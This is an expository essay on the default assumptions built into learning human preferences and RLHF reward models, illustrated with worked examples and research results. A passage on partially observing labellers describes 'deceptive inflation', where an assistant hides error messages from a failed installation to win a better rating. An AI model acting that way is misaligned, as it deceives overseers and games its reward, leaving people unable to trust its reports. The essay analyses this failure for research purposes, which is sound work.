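# Default inductive biases in learning human preferences from feedback

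## What a preference learner assumes before it sees feedback

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their feedback. The feedback may be a comparison between two options, a rating, a correction, or a person's behavior. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good result. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful explanation of a tax form, but most people can pick the better of two explanations. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of AI assistants use to shape how a language model answers. They collect people's judgements of the model's answers, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

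A person who picks one answer over another does not record whether they chose it for its accuracy, tone or thoroughness, and will never see most of the answers that the finished system has to rank. Any method that infers general preferences from a finite set of choices therefore needs assumptions that the choices do not supply. The builder picks some of these assumptions and inherits others from the software.

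### From comparisons to a score

Preference learners usually train on pairwise comparisons. A person, called a labeller, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even these ratings were reduced to a binary signal before training. Each record then holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred that answer to the alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong.

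From these records the builder trains a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a number meant to reflect how much people prefer it. The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in detail, starts from a pretrained language model (the base model) and adds a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

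P(labeller chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The probability is 0.88 if A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and 0.12 if it is 2 lower. Because the probability depends only on this gap, adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as the probability that an answer is correct.

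Training looks for the scores that make the labeller's actual choices most probable. For each record the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset. A record on which the chosen answer leads by 2 costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a record on which the rejected answer leads by 2 costs 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that nobody who uses the formula has to believe that human values are literally scalar or logistic. It is an approximation that often works. It also still dominates practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, although some developers now use generative reward models. In these, as *RRC* (2026) explains, a language model reads both answers and writes out a verdict, with no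 scalar score in between.

Developers use the finished score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the assistant drafts several answers and the system delivers the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the training signal for the assistant itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting away from the starting model. Under the optimal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 7-fold with λ = 1 and about 55-fold with λ = 0.5. Because the size of the score gaps matters as well as their order, two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically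 can still produce different assistants.

### Inductive bias, and two other things called bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another that fits the same data equally well. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins (1995) illustrate it with toy blocks in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. A learner has to work out which blocks are stable on a table after seeing a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. A learner that favours size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while a learner restricted to shape will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the two examples, but only the first predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put.

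Every learner needs an inductive bias, so the term is not a criticism. Training samples are always finite, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) makes the standard point that a learner without inductive bias could not generalise from them at all; the smaller the sample and the harder the problem, the more inductive bias the learner needs. Gordon and desJardins cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner outperforms another on a uniform average over all possible problems. An inductive bias therefore helps only on some class of problems, and the builder has to judge whether learning human preferences belongs to that class. A default assumption, or default, is an inductive bias that applies unless something in the data or the design overrides it.

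Labellers can introduce cognitive and social biases, which are distinct from the learner's inductive bias. They may reward flattery, judge an answer by its opening, or mistake length for effort, all of which Lambert lists among the hazards of collecting preference data. These cognitive biases affect which labels the dataset contains. Social bias enters the data through the choice of labellers and the attitudes they share. If nearly all of them come from one professional workforce, for example, the labels will carry that group's habits and prejudices. Changing the learner would remove neither bias from the data, and inductive bias would remain even if the labellers were flawless. To find out which kind is at work, an auditor can hold the labels fixed and vary the learner. Any change in the inferred preferences is then due to the learner.

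A labeller's cognitive biases and a learner's inductive biases are easier to separate in theory than in a real system. When a labeller picks a long answer because it looks thorough, a cognitive bias produces the label, but whether the learner interprets that label as a preference for length, a mistake, or a sign of something else about the answer depends on its inductive bias.

### Five comparisons and a sixth

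For example, a labeller compares an assistant's answers to factual questions, and the answers differ only in correctness and length. In the first five comparisons, the correct answer happens to be 60 words longer.

| Comparison | Question | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Labeller chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why is the sky blue? | 110 words | 50 words | Correct, longer |
| 2 | How does a vaccine work? | 140 words | 80 words | Correct, longer |
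| 3 | What causes the tides? | 95 words | 35 words | Correct, longer |
| 4 | How does compound interest work? | 160 words | 100 words | Correct, longer |
| 5 | Why do leaves change colour? | 120 words | 60 words | Correct, longer |

The five comparisons alone cannot distinguish between two candidate reward functions. "Prefer correct" gives 2 points to a correct answer and none to an incorrect one. "Prefer long" ignores the content and gives 1 point for every 30 words. On each comparison, both score the labeller's choice exactly 2 points higher than the alternative, so both assign that choice a probability of 0.88 and have a loss of 0.13.

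Suppose we add a sixth question, "What is the capital of Australia?" One answer names Canberra in 40 words, and the other names Sydney in 100. "Prefer correct" gives the Canberra answer a 0.88 probability of winning, while "prefer long" gives it 0.12. A comparison is diagnostic when two candidate reward functions predict different winners, and the table contains no comparisons of this kind.

A reward that mixes correctness and length also fits. If it gives w points for correctness and 2 − w points for each extra 60 words, every value of w reproduces the five choices equally well. On the sixth pair, the Canberra answer then leads by 2w − 2, which is positive, zero or negative depending on w. The five records determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is split between them, and five thousand more records of the same pattern wouldn't determine the split either.

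This is underdetermination, and it comes from which comparisons the dataset includes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons of every kind would determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant has no effect on the trained assistant. Real datasets cover far less. Lamparth and colleagues observe that preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one, and that a larger sample does not solve this. A separate proof shows that even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not determine their preferences without assumptions about how they err. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) names the general phenomenon, calling a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

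*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that the problem also occurs outside a toy table. The researchers trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons. A known reward function generated the labels, so labellers' quirks cannot explain the failures. In one task, a robot arm had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. But nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth works about as well as the absolute distance. The model learned to use the signed distance, which scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. A robot trained on that reward succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward.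 In an arm-reaching task, the reward model's test accuracy was 96.6%, but the robot trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, against 83% with the true reward.

The tie in those experiments was only approximate. In the reaching task, removing the irrelevant features also slightly improved test accuracy, so the data contained weak evidence against them, but not enough to override the learner's default.

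Length is the feature that recurs with language models, much as in the table. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a label does not show which quality decided the choice, so if most of the better answers in a dataset share a feature such as high detail, training may raise the weight on detail even where it is irrelevant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds the opposite error, overcorrection for length, in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias.

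### Where the defaults come in

The choice of w depends partly on the response model, the assumed rule by which a labeller's preferences produce feedback. Five choices of the correct answer are evidence that labellers value correctness if the builder assumes they check the facts, but mostly evidence about what looks convincing at a glance if the builder assumes they skim. Bradley–Terry is itself a response model with many built-in assumptions, including that each answer has a single stable number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the justification to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives such a number from a few axioms about consistent preference. *Lecture 8* also concedes that labellers satisfy essentially none of these axioms. Their preferences drift, depend on framing, and can even be circular.

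Defaults also enter through the prior over reward functions, which is the probability each candidate has before any feedback arrives. A builder who knows why people ask factual questions may think "prefer correct" is much more plausible than "prefer long". The loss given earlier has no term for this knowledge, so in ordinary reward-model training the effective prior is whatever the learner happens to supply.

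The remaining defaults come from the learner's base model, architecture and training procedure. They are the hardest to see because they can sit in choices that nobody would think of as claims about values. One example is weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters that, as *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) notes, acts as a Gaussian prior over them. A builder could fit the five comparisons with one weight for correctness (scored 0 or 1) and one for length, penalising the squares of the two weights equally. The result then depends on the unit used for length, even though the labels and the penalty stay the same. In units of 60 words, the penalty splits the credit evenly and the sixth pair is a tie. In units of 30 words, length gets more of the credit and the Sydney answer wins. In units of 120 words, the Canberra answer wins.

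Large reward models have no such explicit setting, but the same indeterminacy appears when builders train several of them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained independently from one base model, on the same 50,000 or so pairs, gave the same answers different scores, and that a constant offset did not account for the differences. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data, particularly when their base models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds. The second result is more informative for a builder because it traces part of the disagreement to pretraining, which finished before anyone collected preferences.

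### Soft and hard defaults

Defaults differ in whether evidence can overturn them. A soft default makes alternatives less likely, but data can outweigh it. Suppose a builder gives "prefer correct" a prior probability of 99% and "prefer long" 1%. The five comparisons don't change these figures, because both functions predicted them equally well. Then the labeller sees the sixth pair and picks the long, wrong answer about Sydney. That choice is about 7.4 times as probable under "prefer long" as under "prefer correct", so Bayes' rule raises the probability of "prefer long" from 1% to roughly 7%. More choices like that would eventually make "prefer long" the more probable function. How many it would take depends on the prior and on how reliable the labeller is.

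A prior of zero stays at zero when multiplied by 7.4, even after ten thousand such choices, so a hard default of this kind rules out the alternative altogether. A learner that cannot represent a preference for length will typically treat the contrary evidence as noise and infer that the labeller cares about correctness but is careless.

Designers rarely assign zero prior probability to a possibility on purpose. Hard defaults usually come from what the model cannot express. For example, a learner whose inputs omit the shape of a block can never learn that spheres roll. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a labeller who tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because no three scores can satisfy A > B > C > A.

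Hard defaults leave fewer hypotheses in play, so the data narrow them down faster. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks this is rarely a good enough reason to rule hypotheses out. He cites work on molecules in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry did about as well as building the symmetry in, and far better where the symmetry was only approximate. He also relies on a bound on prediction error, measured from 0 to 1, in which giving a hypothesis a prior of P adds at most √(log(1/P)/2n) after n examples. With a thousand comparisons, this term is about 0.05 for a prior of 1% and infinite for a prior of zero. This is a good argument for leaving options open, but the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones, so it gives no assurance about the sixth pair if that source never produces pairs like it.

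The structure of a large neural network rules out very little. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues, about language learning, that the soft constraints within such a network's hypothesis space matter more than the limits of that space. A typical reward model therefore has many soft defaults from its base model, few of them written down, and some hard constraints from the response model on top.

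A builder usually starts with the response model, which specifies what each piece of feedback means, how reliably labellers act on their preferences, and whether one reward function can represent all labellers. Next, the builder chooses a prior over reward functions, a base model and a training procedure. The builder then has to decide how much evidence should overturn a default, test the trained model for unintended defaults, and correct the defaults that have failed.

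## Deciding what each piece of feedback means

After collecting feedback, a builder has to decide what each signal is evidence of. The simplest choice is the one-to-one assumption, under which each signal stands for exactly one preference and each preference produces one signal. A thumbs-up then means that the answer was good, and anyone who thinks an answer is good gives it a thumbs-up. The click alone doesn't establish either claim, since the person may have expected something worse or failed to notice that half the answer was made up.

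### One word for each object

Children face a similar problem when they learn words, because a new word could refer to almost anything in view. They rely on a default called mutual exclusivity, the assumption that an object with a name does not need another. *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (Gandhi and Lake, 2019) describes the classic experiment by Markman and Wachtel. A child who knows the word "cup" sees a cup and an unfamiliar object, and the experimenter says "Show me a dax." Children tend to pick the unfamiliar object, although "dax" could also mean "cup".

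The default of mutual exclusivity helps children learn about ten words a day, but it is sometimes wrong. The same animal can be called a Dalmatian, a dog and a mammal. Children accept this once they have enough evidence, so for them the default is soft.

Gandhi and Lake tested whether neural networks learn the same default. They randomly paired 100 artificial words with 100 artificial objects, trained networks on 90 of the pairs, and then presented the ten remaining words. Each word in training had its own object, so an ideal learner would assign all the probability for a new word to the ten unused objects. None of the more than 400 configurations they tried did this. During training, almost all of the networks shifted toward assigning most or all of the probability to objects that already had names. Adding thousands of one-to-one pairs made no difference. This happens because the training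 objective lowers the probability of every object except the correct one on each example, and the unused objects are never correct.

Assuming mutual exclusivity would have helped a translation system early on. In a standard set of English–German sentence pairs, Gandhi and Lake measured how often a sentence with a new English word also contained a new German word. The rate stayed above 90% for roughly the first 4,000 pairs, then fell below 50% after 37,000 and below 10% after 120,000. A learner would want to rely on this default heavily at first and less as it sees more data.

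These were small networks trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols, so the experiment does not predict how a pretrained language model would handle an unfamiliar word. But it does show that a learner can see thousands of examples of a one-to-one pattern without coming to expect it. Builders of preference learners write the meaning of each signal into the response model rather than rely on the learner to infer it.

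### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for doing this. They treat every signal as a choice that the person made, often implicitly, from a set of options. The builder supplies three things:

- The choice set, C, contains everything the person could have done instead.
- The grounding function, ψ, maps each option to an outcome that has a reward. In robotics, the outcome is a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of the robot's states and actions.
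- The probability rule specifies how likely the person is to choose each option, given the rewards.

The rule is

P(c | r, C) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in the choice set, and β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. With two options that stand for themselves and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

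| Feedback | Assumed choice set | Grounding | What the signal implies if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | Each trajectory stands for itself | The chosen trajectory is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Each trajectory stands for itself | No other trajectory is better |
| Correction by pushing a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's original path, bent smoothly through the new position | No other push would have produced a better path |
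| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1 stands for what the robot did, −1 for what the person expected it to do | After +1, the robot did at least as well as expected |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Pressing stands for stopping at that moment, doing nothing for the rest of the robot's plan | After a press, stopping is at least as good as carrying on |

The last row shows why the recipe is useful, since a press of an off button has no obvious reward but can still teach a robot about its owner's preferences. Suppose a robot is carrying a tray towards some stairs and its owner switches it off. The robot is considering two reward functions. Under one, stopping is worth 3 more than carrying on, and under the other it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, the probability of a press is 0.95 under the first and 0.27 under the second. If the two started out equally likely, the press raises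 the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.78.

The recipe would lead to the same conclusion if the owner had switched the robot off because it was bedtime. The probability rule only partly relaxes the one-to-one assumption. A person with a given preference may now produce any signal in the choice set, some more often than others, but the builder still decides in advance what each signal is about. Praise can be misread in a similar way. The table treats +1 as a comparison between the robot's behaviour and what the person expected, so a learner that is wrong about those expectations will misinterpret it. For example, someone who expected a disaster may praise a mediocre result.

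The choice set also determines how much the learner can infer from a signal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the learner can rule out reward functions that favour the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the route instead, the learner also infers that reaching the goal is good, because the assumed alternatives include routes that never get there. The extra information comes from the builder's assumption about what the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the builder may get an implicit choice set wrong, since nobody observes it.

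### From choice frequencies to reward differences

Once the builder has fixed a response model, learning consists of running it backwards. This is easy for Bradley–Terry because the logistic function is invertible, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that the labeller chooses A over B. Take β = 1 and suppose that labellers choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The formula then gives a reward difference of about 2 between A and B and about 1 between B and C. As before, adding the same constant to every reward would give the same probabilities. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that extends this result to the total rewards of whole trajectories, provided that labellers follow the rule and see everything.

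The inversion also predicts that if A leads C by 3, labellers will choose A over C about 95% of the time, so a frequency of 70% would show that something in the model is wrong. But passing this test shows only that the labellers apply some consistent score. That score could measure how good each outcome looks to them rather than how good it is. The formula would recover it just as accurately, and its output would still be called the reward.

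### Options the labeller never had

Suppose a household robot watches its owner shop for peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. The owner notices only the flashy packet and buys it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to show what happens when the learner is wrong about which options the person considered.

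Suppose the robot is comparing two reward functions. In one, the owner likes flashy packaging, and the expensive packet scores 2 points higher than the other packet. In the second, the owner wants value for money, and the expensive packet scores 2 points lower. The owner's real choice set contained only the expensive packet, so both functions give the purchase a probability of 1 and the robot should learn nothing from it. A robot that assumes the owner considered both packets instead calculates probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. One purchase makes the wrong function, flashy packaging, about 7.4 times as likely as the right one. Ten identical purchases make it more than 400 million times as likely, because the robot counts the same oversight as fresh evidence each time.

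Freedman and colleagues simulated the effect of assuming the wrong choice set, using small grid worlds with a goal square and patches of lava. They gave a simulated person one set of possible demonstrations, let the robot assume another, and compared its behaviour with that of a robot that knew the true set. In every class of error they tested, the median loss of reward was zero, so a wrong choice set often changed the robot's beliefs without changing what it did. They also proved that if the person would give the same demonstration from either of two sets, mistaking the first set for the second lowers reward by exactly as much as the reverse mistake raises it. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected loss is therefore zero.

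Some cases were much worse than the averages. In the worst class, the best demonstration was missing from the person's real options. The person's real options and the options the robot assumed also each included some that the other lacked. Losses in this class were sometimes ten times the largest loss in the classes that met only one of these conditions. For example, suppose a person picks the best of several poor options. If the robot doesn't know about the poor options the person rejected, and believes that several better ones were available, the choice looks like the worst possible one. The robot's estimate then moves towards the opposite of the person's true preferences.

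In a less contrived experiment, the simulated person was told that the world had a "goal" and so considered only routes that ended there. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person's demonstration was long and crossed some lava, so the robot inferred that the person had deliberately rejected the lava-free route. As a result, it earned 0.666 less reward than a robot that knew which routes the person had considered, in a world where the goal feature had a weight of 2.

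All of this evidence comes from toy worlds and simulated people. Builders face the greatest risk with demonstrations, corrections and edits, where the alternatives exist only in the labeller's head. Comparisons between two answers on a screen have the advantage of an explicit choice set. Some errors are also easy to catch. If a person does something outside the assumed choice set, the learner has observed an event its model rules out, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default policy.

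### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller who has the right options can still be mistaken about what they are. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but, from the camera's angle, seemed to be holding it. The evaluators thought they were approving a grasp, but the algorithm applied their approval to what the hand had actually done.

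Lang, Foote and colleagues work out the consequences in general. In their model, the labeller sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible trajectory. The labeller then compares observations by their expected reward under that belief. Writing G for the true total reward of each trajectory and B for the matrix of beliefs, the choice probabilities become

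P(o over o′) = σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

Standard RLHF ignores B. It treats the labeller's judgement of an observation as a judgement of the trajectory that produced it, so the reward it learns measures how good the behaviour looks to the labeller.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the labeller reads only the log. If the assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, the log doesn't mention the program, and the labeller may conclude that the assistant never tried to install it. When the labeller is not suspicious enough, hiding the errors earns a better rating. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the system gains apparent reward by increasing the labeller's overestimate of its work. Their other failure, overjustification, happens when the labeller is too suspicious. A successful installation normally leaves no message,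 and a labeller who takes this as a sign that the work wasn't done will favour an assistant that prints a long report, even though the labeller dislikes long reports. The assistant then gives up real reward to correct the labeller's underestimate of its work. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that earns the highest apparent reward but not the highest real reward must show at least one of these failures, compared with a policy that does the reverse.

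Knowing the labeller's beliefs would help, but it would not always reveal how much they value each outcome. Suppose that a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and that the labeller considers both cases equally likely. If the labeller's choices imply that this log is worth 5, a clean installation and one with suppressed errors could be worth 5 each, 1 and 9, or −90 and 100. Each pair averages 5, so all three would produce the same feedback, however much was collected.

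The feedback stays the same under any change to G that B maps to zero, and the set of all such changes is the kernel of B. Not every change in the kernel is possible, however, because G must be the sum of the rewards for the individual states in a trajectory. Lang and colleagues therefore define the ambiguity as the part of the kernel that some reward function can produce. In their example of the long report, this part is empty, so feedback from a labeller with known beliefs determines the total rewards up to a constant. In the example of hidden errors, it is not empty, so even a learner with a perfect model of the labeller could end up rewarding the suppression of errors.

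The researchers tried the correction in four simulated settings. Standard RLHF found the truly best behaviour in none of them, while a version that accounted for the labeller's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. These results make a good case for modelling beliefs when the builder knows them, but in the experiments the researchers specified the beliefs themselves.

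No real labeller assigns a probability to every possible state of a computer. Lang and Forré propose a more realistic description, in which people think in terms of a few features and value an outcome by adding up its weighted features. In their example, a child, Alice, rates four stories. The builder knows which features matter to children and how strongly Alice perceives each one, but not how much she likes them.

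| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The ratings form four equations in four unknowns. In story 2, one unit of non-linear storytelling plus one of moral lessons is worth 1. In story 4, three units of non-linear storytelling plus two of moral lessons are worth 4. Together, these give non-linear storytelling a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. Story 1 then gives rule-breaking a weight of −2, and story 3 gives scariness a weight of 1. The four ratings are therefore enough to predict what Alice would think of any story with these features.

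If Alice never rates story 3, her ratings contain no information about scariness, and any weight for it fits. Lang and Forré show that background knowledge can make up for the missing rating. If the builder knows that a child's weight for scariness is always the negative of the weight for moral lessons, the answer is again 1. This assumption is a hard default. It gives the right answer for Alice, but if it were wrong, the three remaining ratings could not reveal the mistake.

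Alice sees and understands each story in full, but in Lang and Forré's second example, a reviewer rating blocks of code misses a security vulnerability in one block and rates it as simply valid. If the learner assumes the reviewer noticed everything, it finds that "valid and vulnerable" scores the same as "valid" and concludes that the reviewer doesn't care about vulnerabilities. A learner that knows what the reviewer missed can recognize that the ratings give no evidence about vulnerabilities either way. The builder then knows what information is missing and can collect it. One more rated block, with a vulnerability the reviewer does notice, is enough to determine how much weight the reviewer gives to vulnerabilities.

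The method still depends on knowing what the labeller believed. Lang and Forré weaken this requirement by proving that a broader belief model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but report no experiments with it.

### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

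Even a labeller who sees everything may judge behaviour by a different standard from the one the learner assumes. In tasks with many steps, labellers usually compare short segments of behaviour. Under the standard response model, they prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people respond instead to regret, which is how much worse a segment's decisions were than the best ones available.

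Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 50 at its destination, and starts ten moves away, so its best possible final score is 40. In one segment, the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. After the first segment, the van can still finish with 40, so the segment's regret is 0. After the second, the van can finish with at most 36, so that segment's regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), from the same group, makes the same kind of comparison with two segments that both have a partial return of −2.

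A learner that assumes partial return accounts for the 98% by giving moves towards the destination more reward than moves away, although every move actually has the same reward of −1. The learned rewards therefore measure the quality of each decision instead of its true reward. This error may not show at first, because a van trained on these rewards still drives to its destination. But if a road closes and the best route now begins with a move away from the destination, the learned rewards still penalise that move. A learned reward of −1 per move would have carried over to the new map.

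Partial return has another problem. If every segment has three moves, adding 2 to the reward for each move raises both segments' totals by 6 and leaves the predictions unchanged. But if the reward per move was -1, it is now +1, and the van could get more reward by driving around forever than by arriving. A constant added to the reward for a whole trajectory is harmless, but one added at each step matters when the system can decide when to stop. Comparing segments of different lengths solves this. Under the regret model, even comparisons between segments of the same length can reveal the change, because rewarding the van for continuing to move changes which decisions are best.

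Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described people's choices better than partial return, and that the rewards it recovered led to better behaviour. The human data came from a simple grid world with no randomness, which limits how far the result extends. The regret model also takes more computation, because the learner must recompute the best possible behaviour each time it updates its reward estimate. It requires labellers to know roughly what the best decision would have been, which is plausible for a van on a small map but less so for an expert task. When labellers compare single answers from a language model, the two models differ little, since each answer counts as one step. The difference matters again when they judge parts of a long conversation or of a task with many steps.

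### Changing people to fit the model

Researchers usually deal with a poor response model by looking for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead changed how people give feedback so that it fits the model. They taught participants the rules and scoring of a delivery game like the one above, then asked them to compare segments. In one experiment, participants saw each segment's partial return or regret. In another, they learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it. A third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

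| Intervention | Target | Participants (intervention / control) | Shift towards the target | Rewards learned from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
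| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Significant (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant | Better |

Showing people the quantity works, but it requires the true reward function, which a real project doesn't have. Training is the strongest option that a builder could use. Rewording takes almost no effort, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe its effect as relatively small. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of the two rewordings they tried produced a significant shift towards its target. Training led to worse learned rewards in only one case, even though participants followed the partial-return rule more closely. The researchers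 attribute the worse rewards to partial return's identifiability problems.

The samples are small, and the researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. Ordinary labellers might respond less well than the people who remained.

One can also object on principle that this approach changes the person to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave people's reward functions alone and change only how people express them. They also cite evidence that annotators already adjust their judgements when they believe their answers will train a system, so no way of asking is neutral. This reply works well for the reworded questions, which specify more precisely what the builder wants to know.

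It works less well for training. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, participants trained on regret averaged 6.3 and those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The second group had learned to ignore where the van might get to later, which many of them evidently thought was relevant. Their labels fit the model better partly because they had stopped using their own judgement. The experiment also can't show whether such training leaves people's values intact, because the researchers supplied the values when they taught everyone the scoring. In a real project, the builder is trying to find out the labeller's values, so the builder couldn't check whether the training had changed only how the labeller expressed them.

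## Deciding how rational the labeller is

Once the builder has decided what each signal is about, the next question is how far to trust it. People misclick, get tired and misjudge, so a labeller who prefers A will sometimes pick B. Most preference learners handle this with the choice rule from the previous section, known as the Boltzmann rule. For two options it is

P(labeller chooses A over B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

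When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the labeller chooses at random, and when β is large, the labeller picks the higher-reward option almost every time. The assumed β also determines how large a reward difference we infer from how often the labeller picks each option. If the labeller picks A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, so A's reward is higher by 1 if β is 1, but by only 0.2 if β is 5. The difference is smaller at the higher β because a very reliable labeller who still picks B 27% of the time must consider the two nearly equal.

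### When β is more than a unit

With one kind of feedback, the choice between β = 1 and β = 5 only changes the unit of reward. Comparisons determine the product of β and each reward gap, so a learner that assumes β = 5 infers gaps one-fifth as large as it would with β = 1 and keeps the same ranking. If the builder also divides λ (the penalty for drifting from the starting model) by 5, reinforcement learning produces the same assistant. Ordinary reward-model training omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

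The unit matters once something else in the system fixes the scale of the reward. Suppose the builder penalises the square of each reward gap. The gap that accounts for the 73% then incurs a penalty of 1 under β = 1 but only 0.04 under β = 5, so the penalty constrains the learner much less at the higher β.

The choice of β has a more visible effect when different kinds of feedback are pooled. Suppose people compare videos of a robot and choose the quieter run 73% of the time. They also steer the robot with a clumsy joystick, and take the shorter of two routes 73% of the time. If β is 1 for both kinds of feedback, quietness and a short route are each worth 1 point, and the robot is indifferent between a quiet long route and a noisy short one. If the joystick lowers β to 0.2 for steering, the short route is worth 5 points and the robot should take it despite the noise. We can't tell from the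 two choice rates which value of β is right for steering.

### Fitting β instead of assuming it

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much a default β worsens reward learning. They simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grid worlds. One learner assumed β = 1. A second first estimated β from the simulated person's responses under four known reward functions, with five responses for each, by choosing the β that made those responses most probable. A third knew the true β. All three then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was noisy, the learner that estimated β did significantly better than the one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as the one that knew the true β.

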